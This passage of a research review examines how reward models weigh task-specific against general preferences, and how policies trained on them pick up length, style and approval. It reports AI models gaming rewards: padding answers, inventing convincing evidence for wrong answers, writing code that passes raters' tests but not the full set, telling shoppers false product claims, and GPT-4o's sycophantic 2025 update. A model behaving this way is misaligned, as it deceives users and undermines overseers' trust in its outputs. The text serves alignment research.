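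A prompt's average score is useful for choosing responses across prompts, such as when filtering a training set. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the 30 percent of HelpSteer responses that each reward model scored highest. They then repeated the selection after subtracting the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt. The subtraction didn't change any ranking within a prompt, but it lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The prompt averages had helped the reward models find prompts with better responses.

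If a reward model scores an answer lower when the answer is paired with the wrong prompt, that is evidence that the model can recognise off-topic answers. Its average reward for each prompt matters for selecting data across prompts if those averages track quality. But the claim that general preferences outweigh the task is about how answers are ranked, so it needs evidence from the reward gaps between answers and how those gaps change with the task.

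### The missing measurement

The most direct evidence would be the share of variation in reward gaps that comes from features mattering more on some tasks than on others. Suppose a researcher measures features such as length, formatting and correctness in both responses. A gap on task t can then be written as

Δr = Σ w_k Δf_k + Σ v_k(t) Δf_k + remainder

Δf_k is the difference between the responses on feature k, w_k is the feature's average weight over all tasks, and v_k(t) is how much its weight on task t differs from that average. The first sum is the general effect of the features. The second is the interaction between task and feature, and dividing its variance by the variance of Δr gives the missing share.

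For example, suppose length is the only feature, there are two equally common tasks, and length differences have a variance of 1 on both. If the weight of length is 0.6 on one task and 0.2 on the other, the average weight is 0.4. The general effect has a variance of 0.16 and the interaction has a variance of 0.04, so the interaction accounts for 20 percent of the variance due to length. If the second weight is −0.2 instead, the average falls to 0.2 and the interaction accounts for 80 percent.

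Nobody seems to have measured how much reward variance the task explains in a reward model trained on pooled comparisons, but human preference data provide some evidence. In HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues found that preferred responses were longer than rejected ones by 3.6 percent in the Multilingual data, 8.7 percent in General, 10.6 percent in STEM and 19.4 percent in Code. We can very roughly estimate the weight of length in each domain by dividing the difference by the spread of response lengths there. On that basis, the interaction between domain and length would account for about 30 percent of the variance due to length, mostly because of Code. The preference for longer responses varied in strength across the four domains but never reversed.

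Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, measured 12 features of 29,347 responses that people had rated in PRISM. They subtracted each feature's conversation average, which removes anything shared by all responses to the same prompt. Length, formatting and refusal language were at least as strongly associated with ratings as measures designed to capture qualities participants had been surveyed about, such as factuality and creativity. These associations pool all prompts, so they don't show how much a feature's weight depends on the task.

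Length also affected some people's ratings more than others'. Chen and colleagues found that participants who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings. A comparison of tasks therefore needs to separate the effect of each task from the tastes of the people who chose it.

Zilinskas and colleagues tested a different kind of interaction in the Compar:IA votes, between formatting features. They found no clear evidence that, for example, bold text helps more in an answer that already has headings. This supports adding up the effects of formatting features, but it doesn't show that each feature has the same weight on every task.

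Researchers could measure the missing share by scoring the same pair of responses under several plausible prompts. Zhou and Li's RMGAP already has this layout, with four responses and four prompts for each request. For each pair, the average gap over the prompts is the general part, and departures from that average are the task-specific part. In the football example, the general part is −0.4 and the task-specific part is +1.0 or −1.0, depending on the question. Since the order of the two responses is arbitrary, one can compare squared gaps:

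1.0² / (0.4² + 1.0²) ≈ 0.86

The task-specific part therefore accounts for 86 percent of the squared gap. In the example where the gap stayed at 2, the task-specific part accounts for none of it. A regression on the measured features would show how much each feature contributes to the task-specific part.

Even a large task-specific part of the reward variance could come from shortcuts, such as a reward model favouring headings in mathematics and penalising them in code, as in Curci and colleagues' analysis. The features would need to include an independent check of correctness. Raters could not provide this by scoring correctness alongside overall helpfulness, because of the halo effect. Tests for code and known answers for mathematics would avoid that problem, but open-ended requests would still need careful expert judgment.

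## What probes find inside reward models

A reward model's rankings show which qualities raise its scores, but not whether it also represents qualities that have little effect on them. To find out, researchers examine its activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes before producing a score.

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, describes the last step of this computation. Most reward models turn the prompt and response into a final list of numbers h, which has 4,096 entries in a typical 8B model. They multiply each entry by a fixed weight and add up the results:

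r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

The weights w, called the reward head, are the same for every prompt, so the model scores a poem and a bug fix along the same direction in its internal space. The preferences can still be task-specific, because h depends on the prompt and can include whether the bug fix solves the stated problem. How general they are depends on how much of a reward gap comes from such information and how much from features like formatting.

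### Reading information from activations

The weakest method is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of a response from the reward model's activations. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) evaluates reward models with probes for six dimensions of preference. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the reward model may not use it.

Suppose two entries in h record formatting and correctness, with weights of 1.0 and 0.4. If the wrong answer leads by one unit on formatting and the right answer leads by one unit on correctness, the wrong answer scores 0.6 higher. A probe could still read correctness perfectly from h, whether the weight on correctness were 0.4, 4 or 0. A probe may also find information left over from pretraining that preference training never affected.

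*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) illustrates the gap between what a probe can read inside a reward model and what the model uses to score responses. The researchers took pairs that a reward model ranked correctly and altered the responses without changing their meaning until the ranking flipped. In one test, GPT-4o reworded the parts that affected the score most. In another, the researchers added a warning to the better response and a sentence calling the worse one helpful and safe.

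On reworded HH-RLHF pairs scored by a Skywork reward model, a classifier trained to tell altered pairs from originals was right 50.9 percent of the time using the model's raw activations and 94.6 percent of the time using sparse autoencoder features. But suppressing the features that had become most active restored only 29.5 percent of the flipped rankings. The feature-based classifier may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's wording, which may not be what changed the scores. Suppression also lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 87.0 to 81.4 percent, so some of these features seem necessary for the reward model's ordinary judgments.

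A learned correction to the score worked better against the added sentences, restoring 81.3 percent of those rankings. These sentences are a general cue unrelated to quality, since anyone can add them to any answer. The tests used only pairs whose ranking had flipped, so these percentages don't show how often an added sentence flips a ranking.

### Naming features and reading their weights

Sparse autoencoders, which Movva and colleagues used to describe preference datasets, can also be part of a reward model. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, present a design called SARM. They trained an autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of Llama 3, discarded the later layers, and trained the rest with a new reward head on preference pairs. The score is a weighted sum of the feature activations z:

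r(x, y) = Σ wᵢ zᵢ

The weights show exactly how each active feature contributes. GPT-4o wrote a description of each feature from texts that activated it. The table lists seven of Zhang and colleagues' ten example features.

| Feature, as described by GPT-4o | Weight (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +8.01 |
| General advice | +7.63 |
| Ethical considerations | +7.06 |
| Numerical calculations and problem-solving | +3.51 |
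| Instructions for illegal acts | −5.46 |
| Derogatory and offensive content | −8.28 |
| Harmful actions and advice | −8.77 |

The negative features mostly concern what a response says, so the model represents substance as well as style. Zhang and colleagues also associate the positive features with factual accuracy and technical competence, but the evidence for this is weaker. A feature for calculations identifies a topic, and both answers to a mathematics problem will usually activate it, so much of its contribution cancels in the reward gap. Two of the examples that activate the problem-solving feature seem to be calculations for the same problem, but they give 2,496 and 2,508 joules, so at least one must be wrong.

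The feature descriptions can also leave out style. One example given for the "ethical considerations" feature is a stock closing line that invites further questions. None of the ten features concerns formatting, but they are selected examples, so they can't show how much weight formatting gets overall.

SARM's features must still carry some information about correctness, though the named features don't show where it is. The largest version scored 68.5 percent on factuality and 63.9 percent on mathematics in RewardBench 2, where guessing gives about 25 percent.

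Zhang and colleagues also increased the weight of the feature most closely linked to safety. Scores rose for the preferred responses to safety prompts and hardly changed for other responses. The second result is the informative one, because a larger weight necessarily changes scores wherever the feature is active. They don't report whether safe responses outranked unsafe ones more often.

In an ordinary reward model, many layers may separate a feature from the head, which makes the feature's direct contribution to the score a poor guide to its influence. Nadaf calculated how much each component of two reward models added directly to the score. He then swapped the component's output between the preferred and rejected responses and measured the change in score. The rank correlation between the two measures was −0.256 for a Skywork model and −0.027 for ArmoRM. A component that adds little directly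 can still affect the score through later layers, and other components can compensate for its removal.

### Changing features and neurons

A stronger test is to change a feature and check whether the rankings change. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 responses with Markdown and then strip the formatting without rewording them. They ran both versions through a reward model and looked for sparse autoencoder features that were consistently more active on the formatted one. They set the top ten to zero and used RM-Bench to test six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B.

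In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) used 500 RewardBench examples to find individual neurons whose activity correlated with response length, paragraph breaks, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text. They then fixed these neurons at their median values for every response. The selected neurons made up 1.7 percent of those in GRM, a 2B reward model, and 0.085 percent of those in FsfairX.

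The table shows the percentage of RM-Bench pairs ranked correctly before and after each change. The figures for the six models are averages.

| Reward model | Change | Style favours right answer | Same style | Style favours wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six Llama models | None | 88.1 | 74.2 | 46.2 |
| Six Llama models | Ten features set to zero | 83.0 | 73.1 | 53.5 |
| GRM | None | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 |
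| GRM | 21,500 neurons fixed | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 |
| FsfairX | 1,900 neurons fixed | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 |

Removing the ten features raised accuracy when style favoured the wrong answer and lowered it when style favoured the right one, as expected if the models had been using formatting as a cue. Accuracy on pairs with the same style fell by only one point. By the same rough bell-curve calculation as for Skywork, the style bonus fell by about a third, from 0.64 to 0.43 standard deviations, and the average lead of correct answers fell from 0.65 to 0.62. Most of the style effect remained, probably in part because RM-Bench's elaborate answers are also longer.

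The neuron intervention did much less. It moved GRM slightly in the intended direction and FsfairX slightly in the wrong one. Subtracting 0.001 points per character from FsfairX's scores raised its accuracy to 59.6 percent when style favoured the wrong answer, and lowered it to 82.4 percent when style favoured the right one. FsfairX clearly responds to length, so the selected neurons probably account for only a small part of that effect. Shinoda and colleagues suggest they may have changed too few neurons in FsfairX. A neuron's correlation with a cue is also weak evidence that the neuron affects the score.

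Sun and colleagues also tried a cruder intervention, subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain activations from the activations of every response. Average accuracy on pairs with the same style dropped to 52 percent. They conclude that formatting and quality are entangled in the raw activations. Part of this drop may come from the method, which also shifts the activations of plain responses and can push them outside the range the network normally handles.

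Features can serve different purposes in different reward models. When Sun and colleagues took the features they had found in Skywork and removed them from Tulu 3, Tulu 3's accuracy on pairs with the same style fell from 73.8 to 63.4 percent. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 points when they removed features selected for Tulu 3 itself. They suggest that Tulu 3 uses some of Skywork's formatting features to judge clarity or structure, so removing them would discard useful information.

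Both studies found style cues mainly in early layers. Sun and colleagues searched only the first ten layers, because their autoencoders reconstructed later activations poorly, but Shinoda and colleagues searched the whole network. The preference itself can form much later. In the Skywork model that Nadaf examined, the reward gap reached half its final size only after about 90 percent of the layers, whether the pairs tested helpfulness, safety, correctness or verbosity.

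### Neurons shared by two objectives

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, examined the neurons of models trained on pooled data. They trained 54 small reward models, based on GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, the harmlessness half or both. For each objective, they selected the 10 percent of neurons most active on its data. The two groups shared about 50 percent of their neurons, compared with 30 percent for random selections from the same layers.

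They then set groups of neurons to zero in the models trained on both halves. Removing the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Removing the neurons unique to either objective lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The shared group's effect was at least five times as large as that of either unique group, although at 50 percent overlap it contains only twice as many neurons.

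Tanwar and Atanasova also copied the shared neurons' activations from single-objective models into the pooled models. On harmlessness tasks, activations from the helpfulness and harmlessness models tended to change accuracy in opposite directions. Tanwar and Atanasova interpret this as competition between the objectives for the same neurons. The pattern was almost absent on helpfulness tasks. The removal results could also have a simpler explanation. Highly active neurons may be needed to process any text, and the randomly selected neurons came from the same layers but were not matched for activity.

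Tanwar and Atanasova emphasise that pooled models often did worse than the specialists, but their results also show a benefit from pooling on XSTest, a set of prompts that tests whether a model refuses too readily. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly.

| Training data | Should refuse | Should answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 98.7 | 5.8 | 52.2 |
| Helpfulness | 11.5 | 91.4 | 51.4 |
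| Both | 86.1 | 63.9 | 75.0 |

Each specialist either almost always preferred refusing or almost always preferred answering, so it did well on one kind of request and badly on the other. Training on both halves produced models that often distinguished requests to refuse from requests to answer. Here pooling made a reward model use the prompt more, because neither fixed preference fits both halves of the data. These models are tiny, and the two halves conflict much more sharply than coding and casual chat do.

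### Preferences inherited from the base model

Some preferences in a reward model may come from the language model it was built on rather than from raters. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens in models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 in those based on Gemma 2. A Gemma-based model gave some of its highest scores to forms of "love", while a Llama-based model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest.

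They also compared scores for answers to two questions, one asking for the best thing ever and the other for the worst. Many words scored well on one question and badly on the other, as they should if the model uses the prompt. Other tokens scored badly on both, and a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. The scores therefore have both a task-specific and a task-general part. A general preference can be sensible here, since a noncommittal reply is a possible answer to either question.

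Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. With the words' emotional tone held constant, this effect was significant in two of the ten models when the prompt asked for the best thing and in eight when it asked for the worst. Christian and colleagues suggest that the effect may be left over from pretraining, which teaches a language model to expect common words. Some models also gave very low scores to words for minority groups. The researchers suspect that this comes from the preference data, where such words may appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected responses. A reward model that learns to penalise these words in every context has learned a harmful general cue.

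In that study, the choice of base model explained little of the similarity between reward models once the analysis accounted for their RewardBench rankings. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that the base model matters. On established word lists, Llama-based reward models ranked words about agency, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based ones did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about communion, such as "friends", higher. The effect was medium-sized (Cohen's d of about 0.4).

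The same difference appeared in the probabilities the base language models assigned to these words before any preference training. It also persisted when the team trained its own reward models on both base models with identical data and settings, so differences between raters can't explain it.

This inherited preference depends on the prompt. When asked for the worst thing ever, Llama-based models ranked communion words relatively high, and Gemma-based models did the same for agency words. The bias is therefore at least partly in s(x, y), even though it has little to do with what raters wanted. One-word answers about values are very unlike ordinary responses, so the bias may have a negligible effect when the models compare two bug fixes.

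### What swamping would look like internally

Evidence of swamping inside a reward model would consist of a component of the score that rewards style in the same way on many tasks, task information elsewhere in the network, and a reward head that gives the style component more weight than the task information when they conflict. Removing the style component should then correct the model's rankings without reducing accuracy on pairs with matching styles.

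SteerRM comes close to this last test. Removing ten formatting features corrected a net 7 percent of the pairs where style favoured the wrong answer, so the network already had enough information to rank those pairs correctly. Sun and colleagues don't report these gains by domain. The neuron study located style cues but barely changed the rankings, and SARM's named features were not tested against style in pairs where the two conflict.

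Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, offer the closest test of whether one direction serves many tasks. With two lawyers, they built pairs of good and flawed answers about law, policy and compliance. The flawed answers contained faults such as invented authority or missing caveats but had nearly the same length and structure as the good ones. For each reward model, the team chose the three or four faults it handled worst. They averaged the difference in h between flawed and good answers on training pairs that the model had ranked wrongly, giving one direction per fault. They then edited the reward head:

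w_new = w − αPw

Here Pw is the part of w that lies along these directions. Setting α to 1 removes that part, and a larger α makes the head penalise it. Average accuracy on the chosen faults rose from 62 to 86 percent across eight reward models, while accuracy on the other faults stayed at about 80 percent.

If a single direction worked for every task, an edit based on legal answers should also help with chat, code and mathematics. The table shows the effect on RM-Bench pairs where style favours the wrong answer.

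| Reward model | Chat | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral 7B | 16.5 → 53.8 | 25.3 → 49.3 | 30.9 → 52.9 |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | 32.6 → 50.9 | 32.8 → 45.2 | 36.8 → 43.0 |
| GRM Llama 3.2 3B | 31.8 → 64.3 | 26.2 → 47.1 | 36.2 → 28.9 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 24.3 → 19.9 | 25.2 → 37.4 | 69.7 → 68.2 |

RM-Mistral and Skywork improved in all three domains, which suggests that part of what caused their errors on legal answers also caused errors in the other domains. The other two models improved in some domains and got worse in others, so their errors don't come from one shared direction. Liu and colleagues also conclude that these weaknesses occupy several dimensions.

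The edit used values of α from 1.1 to 2.5, so it added a penalty as well as removing a preference. The RM-Bench results also leave out pairs where style favours the right answer, and the penalty could reduce accuracy on those pairs. A fuller test would include them and add a probe for correctness. If the probe identifies the right answer in a pair that the reward model gets wrong, the head probably gives that information too little weight. If the probe also fails, the network may not have computed which answer was right.

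## What models trained on these rewards learn

A reward model can give a small bonus for style and still rank most ordinary pairs correctly. But a policy trained against it can add the rewarded style to every answer, even where it serves no purpose. A modest preference in the data can therefore cause a large change in behaviour.

### How optimisation amplifies a weak preference

Suppose that a language model ends 20 percent of its answers with a summary, and that raters choose the answer with a summary 55 percent of the time when two answers are otherwise equal. A Bradley-Terry reward model that learns this rate exactly gives summaries a bonus of ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2 points. Under the formula for ideal RLHF, this bonus multiplies the odds of a summary by e^(0.2/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives the share of answers that end with a summary after training.

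| Raters choose the summary | Bonus | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 27% | 65% | 93% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 36% | 94% | over 99% |

Even a slight rater preference for summaries can lead to a policy that nearly always writes one. Best-of-n sampling has a smaller effect. If the part of the score unrelated to summaries has a standard deviation of 1 across answers, picking the best of 64 raises the share of answers with a summary from 20 to about 28 percent.

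Adding summaries does no harm if they help slightly on every prompt, but it makes some answers worse if summaries help only on certain tasks and the reward model ignores the task.

Correctness usually earns a larger bonus. If raters choose the right answer 75 percent of the time, the bonus is 1.1 points, and at β = 0.1 a policy that was right half the time becomes right almost always. On a hard problem that the policy solves once in 100,000 attempts, the formula would still raise the success rate to 37 percent, but a real training run that samples a few dozen answers per prompt would almost never find a correct one to reinforce. Longer answers, by contrast, turn up in every batch, and an update that lengthens one answer also tends to lengthen answers to other prompts, while learning to solve one problem may not help with the next. Changing style is therefore often the easiest way to raise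 the average score.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the general result for any behaviour that a response either has or lacks:

change in frequency = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the behaviour's frequency before training, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(r/β) among responses with and without it, and Z is the average over all responses. The frequency barely changes if p is close to 0 or 1, unless the difference in reward is very large. The exponential gives most weight to the highest scores, so under strong optimisation a few very high-scoring responses can make a behaviour more common even if responses with that behaviour score lower on average.

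Researchers tested the theory on sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. For each factual question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. They then applied best-of-n to a different language model. As n grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on those prompts and less often on the rest, where corrections scored higher. That model was nevertheless more sycophantic overall after RLHF than before.

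### How much of the reward gain came from length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of a policy's improvement came from writing longer responses. They trained 7B Llama models on three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to general questions, Stack contains technical questions with upvoted answers, and RLCD contains conversations with two responses from a language model, one written under instructions to be helpful and the other under instructions to be unhelpful.

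One study grouped responses by length, in 20-token ranges, and compared each group's average score before and after training. An improvement within a group cannot come from a large change in length. The rest of the total gain comes from the policy writing longer responses, which fall into higher-scoring groups.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, before and after | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
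| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain at similar length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of gain at similar length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Same share with a stronger penalty | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

The 2 percent is a rough estimate because the trained and untrained WebGPT models wrote answers of such different lengths that few groups contained both. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model. They attribute 70 to 90 percent of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD to length. Length mattered less on Stack, possibly because technical answers differ more in substance. The Stack model's answers were also close to the maximum length before training, so they had little room to grow.

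In a second experiment, the team replaced the learned reward with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length, which was longer than the starting model's average. Twelve simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, then compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
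| Training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight answers, no training | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Training on length alone matched nearly all of the improvement from preference data. The simulated annotators may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the length-trained model averaged 118 tokens and won 56 percent of comparisons, while the longest of eight answers from the model without this training averaged 141 tokens and won only 48 percent. The penalty discourages padding and repetition, so a policy trained to write more may have to add useful detail. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the policy learned little beyond length from the reward models than that the extra length was worthless.

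The labels favoured longer answers only slightly. On WebGPT, always choosing the longer answer would have matched 55.7 percent of them. But among eight answers to the same prompt, reward and length had an average correlation of 0.72, and training more than doubled the length of the answers.

Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models were unsure about most training pairs. The models' confident predictions, both right and wrong, mostly followed length. The team tried several ways to limit length while training the policy, such as discarding long answers. Some of these runs failed to raise the reward, and answers still grew longer in every run that succeeded. This suggests that the reward model is the main source of the problem.

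Policies built on newer language models have also become wordier. In *RLHF in an SFT Way* (2025), DPO on HH-RLHF roughly doubled the length of answers from a Llama 3.1 8B model already trained on example responses. The choice of labels also affects length. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), DPO on pairs labelled by GPT-4o produced answers about 200 characters longer than DPO on pairs where the larger of two language models always supplied the preferred response.

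### Approval without correctness

A policy that learns to make wrong answers convincing does more harm than one that learns to write longer answers, which may waste a reader's time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two tasks with known answers.

In the first task, a Llama 2 7B model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the second, a 7B coding model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to read and test each one. Raters earned more for correct judgments.

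For the reading task, they trained one policy on a general reward model built from Arena votes and another on a reward model built from people's judgments of arguments about such passages. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. They instead rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because their raters also tended to write a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
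|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. After training, the reading models gave more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence for wrong answers. The coding model wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the raters' own tests. One program passed every test a rater wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set.

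Wen and colleagues also trained policies on true correctness. Accuracy rose, while human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, training did not reward these policies for explaining their answers well, and raters often marked the answers as unsure. Correctness can therefore improve without a matching rise in approval, and the reverse can also happen.

Problems in the experimental setup make the reading results much weaker evidence about ordinary preference training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that neither reward model received the passage. The policy received only the beginning of the passage, which lacked the information needed to answer in about 86 to 88 percent of cases. When they reran the original training, the policy learned to answer with the same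 letter about 98 percent of the time.

They then repeated the experiment with the general reward, but gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched to Llama 3.1, and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, where guessing gives 50 percent. When they kept the newer model but withheld the passage again, accuracy stayed close to guessing. The gain therefore required the passage, though it may have required the newer model too.

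Wen's team said they limited the information deliberately, because real raters also lack time to check long documents. That concern is realistic, but a reward model without the passage can't check an answer against it, so it can score only how plausible the argument sounds. A policy without the passage can learn only to sound more plausible. The original reading experiment therefore had no task-specific signal for general qualities to outweigh. When that signal was available, a reward learned from general preferences helped the policy get more answers right.

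Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, the task-specific reading experiment or the programming experiment, but they found that about a third of the programming prompts had also been cut short. Raters in the original study accepted more wrong answers after the policies had trained on rewards that could not detect the errors, and that finding still stands.

### Feedback before the outcome is known

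Raters may also lack information because they judge advice before anyone has acted on it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with simulated shoppers. A chatbot could see the features of three products, while the shopper, played by Llama 3.1 70B, had to ask about them. The shopper rated the conversation before finding out whether the product met its stated need.

Training on these ratings steadily raised satisfaction while the value of the shoppers' choices fell. Buying nothing had a value of 0, and buying a product without the required feature had a value of −1. The value of buying a suitable product was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. The average value eventually became negative, so shoppers would have done better to buy nothing. Value rose when the simulated shopper saw the outcome before giving a rating.

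A follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), measured what the chatbot claimed about the requested feature. The table shows how often a Llama 3 8B model told the shopper that the cheapest product had that feature.

| Information given to the chatbot | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
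| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The chatbot learned to usually give the answer people would welcome, whatever the product description said. Its claims came to depend less on the facts, even though separate multiple-choice questions suggested that it could still identify the facts almost as well as before.

The effect also spread to other tasks. The earlier experiment trained models only on shopping conversations, but they did worse than the original models on outside tests such as TruthfulQA. Because the raters were simulated, these experiments show what such feedback can teach a policy, but not how often human feedback does so.

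### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered a similar problem with an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which it finished rolling out on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

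The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings probably amplified the shift. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account OpenAI published during the withdrawal, blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

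Changing the relative weights of two reward signals can have a large effect on a model's behavior. Suppose agreeing with a user's mistake lowers the primary signal by 0.3 points and raises the user-rating signal by 0.5 points. If user ratings have a quarter of the total weight, agreeing lowers the total reward by 0.1 points. If they have half, it raises the total by 0.1 points. For a policy that starts out agreeing 20 percent of the time, ideal RLHF with β at 0.05 would lower the rate to 3 percent in the first case and raise it to 65 percent in the second. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its weights.

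OpenAI's offline tests of mathematics, coding and chat generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. That trial relied partly on the same kind of approval that had entered the reward, so it was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update.

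After withdrawing the update, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or unreliable behaviour, even when user trials look good. It also planned to add a testing phase with volunteers and to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback.

The episode is a good example of broad approval outweighing other goals, but it is weaker evidence that general preferences overwhelm task-specific signal in pooled comparisons. Users give thumbs ratings to single responses, and they are rating answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues suspect that these users reward agreement more than independent raters do, because they may share the mistaken belief in the prompt. Arena voters, who also judge answers to their own questions, rewarded agreement even with invalid moral claims.

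A reward for agreement belongs mainly to the task-specific part of the score. OpenAI reported no loss in mathematics or coding. The harm it described was in personal conversations, where a pleasant answer and a good one are harder to tell apart. OpenAI did not report the effect of removing only the user ratings, so how much they contributed to the harm is unknown.

### Gains that length does not explain

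Preference training can improve answers while making them shorter. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) compares several training methods on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares models' answers to difficult user requests with GPT-4's. The two starting models were a model trained only on example responses and a finished instruction-following model. The table gives each model's win rate and average answer length in tokens.

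| Preference training | Trained on examples only | Finished instruction model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9%, 1,254 tokens | 37.6%, 580 tokens |
| DPO | 38.5%, 921 tokens | 54.0%, 533 tokens |
| SimPO | 47.0%, 796 tokens | 54.9%, 505 tokens |
| CPO | 36.0%, 1,588 tokens | 52.1%, 631 tokens |

SimPO and CPO are variants of DPO. All three methods produced large gains, but DPO and SimPO shortened the answers while CPO lengthened them. Whether answers get longer therefore depends on the training method and the starting model as well as on what raters prefer.

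Some improvements also remain after correcting for length. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) reports results for a policy trained for three rounds on comparisons of responses. Its answers grew from 3,281 characters in the first round to 3,786 in the third, but its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o also rose each round, reaching 45.3 percent. A single round of ordinary DPO reached 37.0 percent, and a model trained only on examples reached 33.7 percent.

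*MaPPO* (2025) reports a gain of 5.3 points in length-controlled win rate over repeated DPO, with slightly shorter answers. Both methods are forms of preference training, so the result shows that a better method can add something other than length.

These comparisons rule out length as the main explanation, but not style in general. Length-controlled benchmarks still use an LLM judge to pick the winner, and they don't correct for bold text, confident phrasing or a friendly tone. A policy could score higher in all of these comparisons without getting more facts right.

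Tests with known answers avoid this problem. The rise from 49 to 72 percent in Chandna and colleagues' reading experiment can't come from style, because only the choice of answer counted. Curci and colleagues' results with OLMo 2 also suggest a real improvement in task performance. Benchmark scores rose after training on pairs labelled by an LLM judge, but not after training on pairs that always favoured the larger model's response. The training method and starting model were the same, so the difference came from the preference data.

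## What happens when the general part is reduced

If general cues crowd out the task-specific signal, weakening them should make reward models and policies more accurate on the task, and shorter answers alone would not show that. Two repairs described earlier gave some support for this prediction. Training first on pairs with small general gaps raised RewardBench accuracy, and switching off formatting features corrected some rankings. Other researchers have trained on each domain separately, added pairs in which style cannot predict the label, removed length from the score, or given the judge explicit criteria.

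### One domain against a mixture

The simplest fix is to stop pooling preference data from different tasks. *DMoERM* (2024) proposes reward models with separate experts for different tasks, and includes a small test with preference data for roleplay, casual conversation and text creation. The table shows accuracy in percent on each task's own test pairs, where guessing gives 50.

| Training data | Roleplay | Conversation | Text creation |
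|---|---|---|---|
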